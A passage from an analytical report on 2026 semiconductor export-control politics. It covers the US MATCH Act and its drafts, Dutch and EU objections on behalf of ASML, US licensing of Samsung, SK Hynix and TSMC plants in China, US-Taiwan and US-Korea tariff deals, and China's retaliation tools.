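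A wider ban might have little effect on etching and deposition. Chinese machines are already close to the necessary standard, though they may be slower and China couldn't quickly make enough to replace all of Tokyo Electron's. Barring Tokyo Electron would also give some of its business to Chinese rivals. Barring ASML is more likely to hurt advanced production, but output would probably fall gradually over several years. Critics quoted by IO+ warn that Chinese companies would use that time to take ASML's machines apart and copy them. The companies can already do that with machines they own, but they would have less to lose by trying if ASML's engineers no longer came to the factory.

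## The US bill to make allies match its equipment controls

American officials have spent four years asking the Dutch and Japanese governments to control more machines and refuse more licences. The MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, would put a deadline on those requests. If an ally missed it, the US government would have to impose American controls on that ally's companies.

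### Machines and factories

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, contains two sets of controls. The first covers certain machines going to anyone in China, and the second covers nearly everything that certain factories might buy.

The bill would cover all immersion DUV lithography machines, including older models that the Dutch list omits because their overlay error is above 2.40 nanometres. It would also cover tools for making the vertical connections in stacked memory such as HBM, tools that etch at very low temperatures, and tools that deposit cobalt. Equipment that already needs an American licence for any destination in China would go on the bill's list automatically. Officials would have to add any other machine or component that China can't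 make in large numbers and at a quality close to the market leader's.

That last test makes sense in principle, because blocking a machine that China can make itself loses the allies sales and adds little to their security. Foreign etching tools might be exempt under it, since Chinese ones are close to the required level. But in practice most of the advanced foreign ones would stay on the list, because they already need an American licence.

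The factory controls cover any plant in China that makes advanced chips, all plants of the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. Another clause adds companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with any of these, wherever they are based. Read literally, it could restrict sales to a European chipmaker that works with Hua Hong. The clause also refers to the wrong paragraph of the bill, which suggests hasty drafting. Baumgartner later dropped the clause.

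For these factories, the licence requirement covers any product that is or could be subject to American export rules. This includes almost every foreign machine, because a single controlled American part or ordinary chip is enough to bring a machine under the requirement.

Suppose ASML wants to sell an immersion machine to a Chinese company that makes chips for cars. The machine controls would forbid the sale, even though the company's factory does nothing advanced. The factory controls would forbid ASML from selling SMIC even a much simpler DUV machine, without the water layer. ASML could still sell the simple machine to the maker of car chips, unless officials decided that China had nothing comparable. It could also sell an immersion machine to one of Samsung's existing Chinese factories, because the bill exempts plants that foreign companies already own and run in China. The exemption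 would not cover a new Samsung factory there.

### The deadline

Under the bill as introduced, officials would have 60 days from enactment to list the machines and factories. Talks with allied governments would begin at once, and after 90 days officials would tell Congress which allies had not yet acted. By day 150 they would have to certify that all allied supplier countries had adopted equivalent controls, or name the ones that had not.

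Any friendly country that makes the listed equipment or its components counts as an allied supplier. In answers to parliament on 12 May, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, named Japan, South Korea, Germany and other European countries as producers of chipmaking equipment (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*). One slow country would therefore be enough to prevent the certification.

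If some allies missed the bill's deadline for matching American controls, the US controls on sales would apply only to those countries, but the controls on servicing could also affect countries that had complied. Tokyo Electron, for example, might need American permission to repair a machine at SMIC because Germany had missed the deadline, even if Japan had done everything the US wanted. American officials could lift the requirement for a country that had complied, but the bill doesn't oblige them to.

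To comply, an ally would have to stop sales of the listed machines to all of China, except to the exempt foreign-owned plants, and refuse the listed factories almost everything. The bill as introduced requires a "policy of denial", which leaves less room for exceptions than a presumption of denial, but it accepts other rules with "the same practical effect". So the Netherlands could in theory keep a regulation that names no country and turn down every Chinese application.

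If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027. The Dutch and Japanese have followed an American equipment rule five times since 2022, and only the Dutch changes of April 2025 took less than 150 days. Those changes mainly added items to a list, which is easier than promising to refuse sales.

### How Washington could enforce it

American officials could claim jurisdiction over a Dutch machine directly, using the foreign direct product rule or a de minimis threshold of zero. They could also restrict what allied companies do with essential American components, for example by letting Cymer export its lasers from California only if they don't go into machines for China.

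The Dutch government would find it harder to contest US controls on components than US orders to ASML itself. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, European governments objected to American orders aimed at companies on their own soil. A condition on exporting a laser from California is an ordinary export control, even if it affects ASML's factory in Veldhoven in much the same way as a direct order.

Baumgartner's revised text would also require American officials to write to the heads of the foreign companies concerned, explaining the new controls and the penalties for breaking them. A chief executive would then have to weigh those penalties against the wishes of a home government that considers the sale legal.

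An ally that complied could later lose its exemption. If officials found that it had materially weakened its controls, they would have 60 days to tell Congress and reimpose the American ones. The revised text counts a change in how a government handles licence applications as a weakening, even if its published rules stay the same. Before exempting a country, officials would also have to explain to Congress how they would monitor it. These provisions are a serious attempt to deal with the secrecy of licensing decisions, and they would mean American officials checking Dutch decisions every year.

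### How the text has changed

Baumgartner offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a replacement for the whole bill, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), less than three weeks after introducing the original.

| | Introduced bill | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
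| Licensing policy for sales | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Immersion DUV | All models, by name | Apparently all models, by reference to the US control list |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The maximum wait would grow from 240 days to 300. Officials could grant the extension only if allies were already taking concrete steps and officials certified that the delay was worth the risk of China stockpiling machines.

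The substitute no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, but it still covers any factory of theirs that makes advanced chips. The introduced bill's preamble also listed 15 Chinese chip and equipment companies as deserving comprehensive controls, including ACM Research, which is based in California. Baumgartner removed all the names. The substitute adds a list of parts for officials to examine, including DUV light sources, optics and radio-frequency power generators, so component makers such as Zeiss and Gigaphoton have more reason to worry about the substitute than about the original.

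He also added protections for American toolmakers. Officials could not use the extension in a way that hurt these companies' technological lead over allied competitors. Under a separate clause, the act does not direct officials to impose controls on American companies that their allied rivals do not face.

The change on servicing may be smaller than it looks. The operative part of the substitute only requires a licence for servicing, but US officials would also have to certify each year that they and their allies review applications "under the same standard". That phrase could refer to the presumption of denial in the paragraph before it, or it could just mean that American and allied officials should use the same test. Sjoerdsma told parliament in May that the starting point would be refusal.

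The Senate began with a separate text, and congressional leaders have since negotiated a version to attach to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. According to Faisal, this version gives allies 150 days, as in the introduced bill, and lets companies such as ASML service restricted tools in China if they get American permission. Faisal describes the servicing provision as a softening from an outright ban. How much it helps ASML depends on how officials review licence applications. If they refuse nearly all of them, the provision would stop the same work as a ban, though officials could still make exceptions, such as for a safety fault, without going back to Congress.

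### Where the bill stands

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. The House passed its own version of the defence bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the MATCH Act in the final version, along with two bills on chip sales. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and Faisal reports that Scott gave it on 3 December.

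Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) gives a more cautious account, relaying a Politico report that Scott signalled support for a group of bills that committee members want in the package. In either case, leaders must still publish the final defence bill, which Bloomberg expected as soon as this week, both chambers must pass it, and the president must sign it.

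Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching the MATCH Act to this year's bill would give it a very good chance of becoming law. Congress could still drop it at the last moment, as it did with an AI chip measure last year. Its sponsors would then have to get it passed separately before this Congress ends in early January, or reintroduce it in the next one.

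### The arguments in Congress and in the industry

Supporters' first argument is about backfill, the Foundation for American Innovation's main complaint, and the introduced bill includes a finding that America's adversaries are exploiting gaps in the controls. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further in April, saying, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips" (quoted in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). That is too strong, since Chinese factories already have more than 300 DUV machines and would go on making chips with them for some time. It is more plausible that losing access to the tools would limit how fast China could expand production.

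The two-country example offers a better argument for the bill. In it, country B gained 6 by selling while A restricted. If A can also block B's sale, B gains nothing by refusing to restrict, and can only choose between restricting its company under its own law and having A restrict it under A's. B also has less reason to fear that a third country will take its orders, since A would block those sales too. This argument assumes that A can stop the sales. The US could probably stop ASML's because of the lasers, but it would have more difficulty stopping those of an etching toolmaker that could replace its American parts.

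ASML has repeatedly called the bill a bad idea that would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Digitimes report. According to IO+, the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. That must be most of ASML's expected sales in China this year, so it is an upper limit that does not account for replacement sales. Xinhua reports that Zeiss warned the measures would burden European high-tech companies disproportionately and could disrupt supply chains.

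European companies could also be caught between American and Chinese law. In April China's government issued regulations that allow it to retaliate against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* that China has announced a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help to carry out such laws. If ASML obeyed an American order to stop serving a Chinese customer, it might be put on that list. A Dutch order would give Beijing a weaker legal argument for retaliating, so ASML would probably be safer under Dutch controls than under identical American ones.

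### The Dutch response, May to December

In his answers of 12 May, Sjoerdsma said the cabinet viewed the bill with concern and had raised its objections with Congress and the American government. He opposed any American law that applied to Dutch exports, because each country is responsible for its own controls. But he said the Netherlands generally shares its partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. He described Dutch policy as "surgical", aimed at preventing weapons proliferation and unwanted uses.

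A second set of answers on 15 June mostly repeated the first. This time, members of parliament asked whether any Dutch or European instrument could protect companies from the American law. Sjoerdsma replied that EU law has several ways to soften the effect of foreign extraterritorial rules, but refused to speculate about using any of them against a bill that might still change or fail. He also did not answer a question about whether a servicing ban could expose ASML to breach-of-contract claims.

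Later that month he went to Washington and met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) quotes him, via Reuters, as saying, "If cooperation becomes cooperation by force, that's undesirable from our point of view". On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI and chip supply chains. The Dutch had signalled early on that they wanted to join but waited for the EU to do so first. The cabinet was evidently willing to work more closely with Washington on chips while it opposed this bill.

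Dutch politicians became blunter in late November, as the defence bill approached. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in publicising the quarrel. The next day Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma was working closely with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass. He also warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. That would be an exaggeration under the House texts, which exempt existing foreign-owned factories and might leave some simple machines uncontrolled.

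快科技 reports that members of parliament backed the government and that some called for protective measures at the European level. Sjoerdsma said publicly in June that he would not discuss any particular instrument, which leaves countermeasures possible without committing him to any.

At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands. Germany also has companies of its own to protect, Zeiss and Trumpf. Several of the ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination through dialogue instead, according to Xinhua. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, was worried but said he would wait to see what Congress decided. The ministers announced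 no retaliation.

Šefčovič also insisted that European controls were "effective" and that there was "no leakage", as Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports. This doesn't answer the American complaint, because leakage normally means goods that reach a buyer in breach of the rules, and the sponsors of the MATCH Act object mainly to machines that ASML sold legally.

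The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, joined the criticism just before a technology summit with France on 2 December, calling the bill "extremely unwise". By then Sjoerdsma had been lobbying against it for six months. He and his colleagues had not persuaded Congress to drop it, though its servicing provisions had become milder on paper.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan has about as much to lose as the Netherlands, since Tokyo Electron depends more on China than ASML does and Nikon makes immersion machines. Japan's 2023 rules already require individual approval for sales to China, so the Japanese government would mainly have to change how it decides on applications. It would also have some assurance that Dutch, Korean and American companies could not take the orders Japanese companies lost.

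South Korea's interests are more mixed. It would have to write controls for toolmakers that its current list largely leaves out. But the bill would also make it harder for CXMT and YMTC, which compete with Samsung and SK Hynix in memory, to expand. It would exempt the Korean companies' existing factories in China. The South Korean government might quietly welcome that if it cared mostly about its memory industry.

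It is hard to establish from the European side whether either government has told Washington this. Sjoerdsma confirmed that the Netherlands has been in touch with other technology-producing countries about the bill, but when a member of parliament asked about Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, he kept the content of those talks confidential. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica while lobbying against the MATCH Act, so the fact that Japan and South Korea had already joined, and that Taiwan had expressed support, doesn't show that they accept the act.

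### A dispute over aims or over who decides

Dutch and European officials say the dispute is about authority, and some evidence supports them. The Netherlands licenses most of the same lithography machines, it joined Pax Silica, and Šefčovič offered to deepen cooperation. According to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), the EU said it shared the American aim while warning against coercion.

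The Dutch object to how much the bill would restrict, as well as to US authority over their exports. The bill would leave those exports under Dutch law as long as the Netherlands refused the same sales, but the cabinet has not publicly offered to do that, and Sjoerdsma says the restrictions go much too far. In Washington he spoke of keeping sensitive technology from military users, a goal the bill's sponsors share. But the sponsors also want to hold back China's whole capacity to make advanced chips, so the bill would deny immersion machines to Chinese factories that make chips for cars.

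A government might refuse a restriction it liked if it came with an ultimatum, because giving in could invite another, so the Dutch record from before the bill is more informative. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of older immersion machines, when no American law set it a deadline. It could have used that power to end those sales to China, but ASML sold almost as much in China in 2025 as in 2024, its peak year there.

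## South Korea and Taiwan under US licences and tariffs

The Dutch dispute with Washington is over a European company's sales to China, but South Korea and Taiwan have a more pressing concern, which is getting equipment to the factories their companies own there. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all make chips in China with American machines, and since January 2026 they have needed new US permission each year to bring in more. They also rely on American customers to buy their AI chips and memory, and President Trump keeps threatening tariffs on those sales. Both governments bargain over exemptions and tariff rates, but neither has publicly contested the export controls as the Dutch have.

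### Korean memory factories in China

SK Hynix's plants in China provide 30 to 40 percent of its capacity for DRAM and for NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, according to 观察者网's *韩国芯片“爆单”背后* (2026), a Chinese summary of an East Asia Forum article. Those plants are in Wuxi and Dalian. Samsung makes about a third of its NAND in China, at its plant in Xi'an. Both companies make their HBM in South Korea.

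The American equipment rules of October 2022 could have crippled these factories, but BIS gave their owners one-year exemptions and, in 2023, "validated end-user" status. This status had no end date and let suppliers ship approved American machines, parts and software to the named factories without applying for a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) announced the end of this status on 29 August 2025. BIS would still license whatever the existing factories needed to keep running, but it did not intend to license extra capacity or better technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the government was closing loopholes that put American companies at a disadvantage. Micron probably has the most to gain, since it competes with both Korean firms and has no comparable factories in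 China.

The withdrawal took effect on 31 December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that it would add 1,000 licence applications and 495 hours of paperwork a year, or about half an hour per application. This paperwork is a minor burden compared with the uncertainty, because a memory factory takes years to pay for itself and its owners no longer know whether they will be able to re-equip it.

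South Korea's trade ministry responded by telling Washington how important the plants' stable operation was to the world's chip supply, and kept negotiating. One day before the deadline, the US government granted both companies annual licences for 2026, as reported in The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. The licences limit how many machines the companies can bring in. Talks on permits for 2027 were continuing on 4 November 2026, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*. Since last year's decision came at the last moment, a delay into December doesn't suggest a refusal.

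American officials may be allowing more than their stated policy suggests. Nam says the annual licences exclude equipment for upgrades. But *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (Коммерсантъ, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory. Samsung told Reuters it was upgrading in close cooperation with Washington. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. They could be using machines they already had or ones that need no American licence, or officials could be making exceptions.

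Samsung and SK Hynix are also preparing for tighter rules. They have been evaluating etching machines from the Chinese company AMEC for their plants in China, according to a Reuters report summarised in TVBS's *三星、SK海力士測試中國晶片設備 美國管制風險催生新備案？*. If they buy the machines, AMEC will have gained two of the industry's most experienced customers because of the American restrictions.

### What the HBM controls cost

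The December 2024 controls on HBM hurt Samsung more than SK Hynix. Reuters reported that Chinese buyers had provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, partly because companies such as Huawei were stockpiling. By December, analysts' estimates were closer to 20 percent. SK Hynix had little Chinese HBM business to lose because it sold most of its output to Nvidia.

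In January 2025 Samsung told investors that export controls would hold back its HBM sales that quarter. It also lost an indirect route to China in April, when Washington stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 there, a processor that used Samsung's memory. But the controls explain only part of Samsung's fall to 15 percent of the HBM market by mid-2025, since it was also struggling to get Nvidia to approve its newest HBM for other processors. The lost Chinese sales did no lasting damage to its market share, which was 33 percent a year later, even though Samsung still couldn't sell HBM directly to Chinese companies without an American licence.

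The AI boom made the loss easier to bear, because American cloud companies are short of memory and will buy what Samsung can't sell to Huawei. AI demand helped push Samsung's exports past $200 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics wins record $200b export award amid AI memory boom* (2026). SK Hynix already earned more than 60 percent of its revenue from American customers in 2024.

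South Korea still sends many chips to China. It exported $17.2 billion of them to mainland China and Hong Kong in May 2026, according to 观察者网, and its chip exports to all destinations came to $44.8 billion in June. If May's total was similar, almost two-fifths went to mainland China and Hong Kong, though some of those chips end up in products for foreign customers.

NAND has also benefited less from the boom than HBM. NAND prices fell in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027 after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders. Chinese buyers can therefore still influence the market for about a third of the bulk memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make, even if they matter little for HBM.

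### TSMC and Huawei

In 2020 TSMC gave up Huawei, its largest Chinese customer, which had provided about 14 percent of its revenue the year before. When the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, TSMC kept supplying it, because chips made in Taiwan contained too little American content to fall under the rules. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei-designed chips that foundries made with American tools. TSMC immediately stopped taking new orders from Huawei and shipped it the last chips in mid-September.

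Losing Huawei barely slowed TSMC, because other customers filled its production lines. Its revenue in dollars rose by about 31 percent in 2020. Samsung couldn't take Huawei's orders either, since it also uses American tools. TSMC announced plans to build an advanced factory in Arizona on the same day that BIS announced the rule, so the link between export controls and American factories is older than Trump's tariffs.

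In October 2024, TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC traced the chip to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, then stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American government. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. CSIS, citing government officials, later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million such chips. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two of them, so this would be enough for about a million processors.

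Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department's inquiry could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more for TSMC. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the sales, so a $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million. American rules had prohibited supplying Huawei since 2020, as CoCom's rules had prohibited the sale of Toshiba's milling machines. Adding Huawei to another list would not have helped, because TSMC didn't know who would use the chips.

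In its January 2025 rules on customer checks, BIS told foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI processor unless an approved designer or packaging company shows otherwise. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS greatly narrowed the fast track for chips that go through approved packaging companies, to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in third countries. Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms also used this route. They may lose legitimate customers, or at least serve them more slowly, because of a scheme that exploited TSMC.

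### Nanjing and the newest processes

TSMC's factory in Nanjing, whose processes are several generations behind the best, also lost its standing American permission at the end of 2025. TSMC said its new annual licence "ensures uninterrupted fab operations and product deliveries", according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Taiwan's economy ministry had put the plant at about 3 percent of TSMC's capacity. Losing it would be a minor problem for TSMC, far less serious than the disaster SK Hynix would face if it lost Wuxi and Dalian.

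The Taiwanese government also has its own restriction, which applies to the United States as much as to China. TSMC may use a process abroad only if it is older than the newest one in Taiwan. For years officials described the required gap as one generation, and in late 2025 they said it would be two. The rule helps keep the most advanced production in Taiwan, and many Taiwanese think the island's lead in chips gives other countries a reason to defend it, an idea known as the "silicon shield".

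### Factories in exchange for lower tariffs

In January 2026 the unofficial embassies of the United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum that tied tariffs to investment. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in chips, energy and AI in the United States, and Taiwan would provide credit guarantees for at least another $250 billion, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade* (2026). The United States would cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent, Focus Taiwan reported. The Commerce Department called the investments new, but Regfollower reports that they include $100 billion that TSMC had pledged in 2025, which leaves $150 billion in new investment.

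The memorandum also covers future chip tariffs under Section 232, which lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. Supply Chain Dive's *US, Taiwan ink tariff deal* reports that a Taiwanese company building an American factory can import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the chip tariff, and 1.5 times once the factory is finished. For a factory designed to process 20,000 wafers a month, that means 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The company would pay a reduced rate on imports above the quota during construction. Because the allowance shrinks when a factory opens, a company that wants to keep its imports duty-free has a reason to start building the next one.

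US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the goal was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip capacity to the United States. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the talks for Taiwan, said in February that this was impossible because the industry's network of suppliers and engineers had taken decades to build. She had earlier rejected Lutnick's idea of splitting production evenly between the two countries.

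South Korea made its own deal with the US in 2025, promising to invest $350 billion there in return for a general tariff of 15 percent. In a joint statement that November, the US promised South Korea chip tariffs no worse than those of any country with at least as much chip trade, which in practice meant Taiwan. So every concession on chip tariffs that Cheng wins for Taiwan should help Samsung and SK Hynix too.

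Neither deal has settled the matter. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the bargaining, and the administration turned to Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, to investigate 16 trading partners for excess capacity (應, 2026, *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心*). According to TVBS's *產能過剩301調查 對台課15%未達標恐飆25% 報告點名半導體*, the investigators have proposed a 15 percent tariff on Taiwan, which could rise to 25 percent if it misses its targets, and their report names semiconductors. Washington makes a similar complaint about South Korea's plans to make more memory at home. The complaint is odd for AI memory, which has been in short supply all year, but more reasonable for NAND.

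SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York. In return, SK Hynix wanted a US export licence to install more American machines at its site in Dalian, China, according to a Reuters report summarised by 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구*. One building in Dalian has had empty space since 2023, when a slump in memory prices interrupted the installation of equipment. Making more chips there would have helped pay for the New York plants.

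Nam reports that Kessler held to the policy against expansion at a meeting in late October. SK Hynix argued that filling an existing cleanroom was not expansion, but the argument was unconvincing because the purpose was to make more chips. By 4 December Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A spokesperson for the state's governor, Kathy Hochul, blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment.

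The licence was probably not the only reason. A source told Reuters that the weak NAND market had contributed, and in October SK Hynix had shelved a plan to list Solidigm in the US. SK Hynix had also just pledged to return $75 billion to shareholders, so it could presumably have paid for a factory it badly wanted. Still, American officials refused to relax the export policy even when $45 billion of investment depended on it.

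The same day, Trump attended the groundbreaking for another TSMC plant in Arizona and credited his tariffs with bringing it there. He also threatened tariffs of 100, 200 or 300 percent on companies that don't build in the United States, and named South Korea among the countries he said had taken advantage of the US (Jie, 2026, *Trump’s 300% tariff threat piles pressure on Samsung, SK hynix*).

### Why both comply

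One explanation is that both governments depend on the United States for their defence. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea under a 1953 treaty. Taiwan has no such treaty, but it buys most of its weapons from the United States and hopes for American help if China attacks. In August 2025 President Lee Jae-myung said that South Korea could no longer rely on the United States for security while relying on China for its economy, now that Washington was moving to contain China. He also said that South Korea couldn't act against basic American policy. Four days later BIS announced that it was withdrawing the Korean factories' standing permission.

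The other explanation is that the companies cannot operate without American technology and customers. The US government could stop American toolmakers from supplying Samsung or TSMC anywhere, including in their home countries, which would threaten their entire business and not just their Chinese sales. North American customers provided about 70 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and Chinese customers about 11 percent.

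If security were decisive, the South Korean and Taiwanese governments would probably restrict sales to China even where American law doesn't apply. If technology and customers mattered more, companies would probably stop selling once American law applied to them, and their governments would do little beyond what that law required.

TSMC's dealings with Huawei fit the second explanation better. Taiwan needed American protection as much in May 2019 as in September 2020, but TSMC kept supplying Huawei until the direct product rule covered its chips. Samsung likewise sold HBM to China until the United States controlled those exports, and South Korea still has no HBM control of its own. The best evidence for the security explanation is Taiwan's own listing of Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, but Taiwan gave up little by listing them because American rules had already ended the most valuable sales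 to both companies.

However, both examples are mainly about companies, and a government may have other motives for letting them comply. South Korea and Taiwan also gain commercially when China can't buy good equipment. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reports an analysis that the MATCH Act would burden the Korean plants in China but help Samsung and SK Hynix keep their lead by slowing CXMT and YMTC. TSMC benefits in the same way when SMIC struggles to expand.

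South Korea and Taiwan both depend heavily on American protection, tools and customers, and both compete with Chinese chipmakers, so these two cases can't show which motive matters most. A country with only one of these reasons to comply would be a better test. The Netherlands doesn't qualify, because it is also an American ally and ASML needs American parts. But it loudly opposes the MATCH Act, which shows that dependence on Washington doesn't guarantee a quiet ally. The Netherlands has the EU's support and is defending its own exports, while the Korean and Taiwanese companies need American licences just to keep their Chinese factories supplied.

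### Whether tariffs make them less willing

Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington is putting heavy costs on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs, a grievance that Chinese state media already encourage. Unlike the penalty in the two-country example, a tariff that applies whether or not South Korea restricts sales to China gives South Korea no reason to restrict them, and the tariff uses up goodwill and money.

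Taiwan's agreement does link chip tariffs to security cooperation, at least on paper. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* promises favourable chip tariffs "taking into account Taiwan's economic and national security alignment". That makes better treatment partly a reward for cooperation, but the reward is worth less if the president can threaten a new tariff at any time.

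Taiwanese officials have asked for firmer terms. In June Cheng wanted Washington to settle the quotas and exemptions before imposing any chip tariff and said that, until then, "the later the better", according to 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). In July she said that a new 10 percent duty on some Taiwanese goods was not final, Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reported. By late November she was saying that the uncertainty over import tariffs was gone, and she quoted TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, as saying that Taiwanese companies did not fear competition in the United States but needed fair treatment, according to DIGITIMES's *美國關稅不確定性消除？* (2026). Trump made his 300 percent threat the following week. None of Cheng's complaints was about export controls, and she neither offered nor threatened to relax Taiwan's.

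Moving factories abroad could reduce Taiwan's willingness to cooperate on export controls more than tariffs would. If Taiwan cooperates partly because it expects protection, and many Taiwanese think their factories are one reason for that protection, then an American plan to take 40 percent of the capacity gives Taiwan less reason to cooperate. Cheng's refusal and the two-generation rule suggest that the government takes this risk seriously.

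Polls show that the United States has lost some goodwill in South Korea and Taiwan. The Pew Research Center found that the share of South Koreans with a favourable view of the United States fell from 77 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025, the year Trump imposed new tariffs. In Taiwan, surveys by Academia Sinica, the national research academy, found that the share who considered the United States trustworthy fell from 45 percent in 2021 to 34 percent in 2023, before those tariffs. Neither question was about export controls, and people who dislike American trade policy may still want to keep advanced machines out of China.

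South Korea has few controls of its own to relax, so a less cooperative government would more likely turn down new requests, such as for its own HBM rule or the controls on toolmakers that the MATCH Act would demand. Taiwan could be slower to help with future inquiries like the one into Sophgo, in which American investigators relied on what TSMC told them.

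## Chinese retaliation against Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea

The allies depend on China as well as on the United States. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, coatings and electronics, and is the main source of gallium and germanium. In the two-country example, each country came out 2 ahead when both restricted. If China retaliates by imposing a cost of 3 on each country that restricts, each ends up 1 behind, and the agreement isn't worth keeping even if nobody cheats.

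### How China can raise the cost

China's simplest method of retaliation is to require export licences. On 3 July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium from August. The Dutch government had published its first equipment regulation three days earlier, and Japan's was due to take effect later that month. Both regulations took effect on schedule. China's licence requirement formally covers every destination, but officials can approve one country's orders while delaying another's.

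China can also ban exports to a particular country. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after BIS issued its new rules on equipment and HBM. In January 2026 it barred sales of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and to anyone else who would strengthen Japan's armed forces. In the same notice, it threatened people in other countries who pass Chinese goods on to those users. *2026년 중국의 대일본 이중용도 품목 수출통제 조치의 함의와 시사점* (류, 2026) compares this threat to an American secondary boycott.

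Investigations threaten a company's sales in China rather than its supplies. In January 2026, China opened an anti-dumping case against Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to make chips, according to Li's *China signals photoresist localization shift in supply chain standoff with Japan*. Such a case can lead to import duties, and it worries exporters long before any are imposed.

China's blocking rules, issued in 2021, let the commerce ministry forbid compliance with a foreign measure that it considers unjustified. A Chinese company harmed by someone else's compliance can sue for damages. If ASML obeyed an American order to stop repairing a machine in Shanghai, the factory could sue it, and the Chinese government could also retaliate under the April 2026 regulations. But punishing ASML too harshly would drive away engineers whom Chinese factories want to keep.

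China's commerce ministry has promised "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act passes, according to Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026). It hasn't said what the measures would be.

### From yttrium to an etching machine

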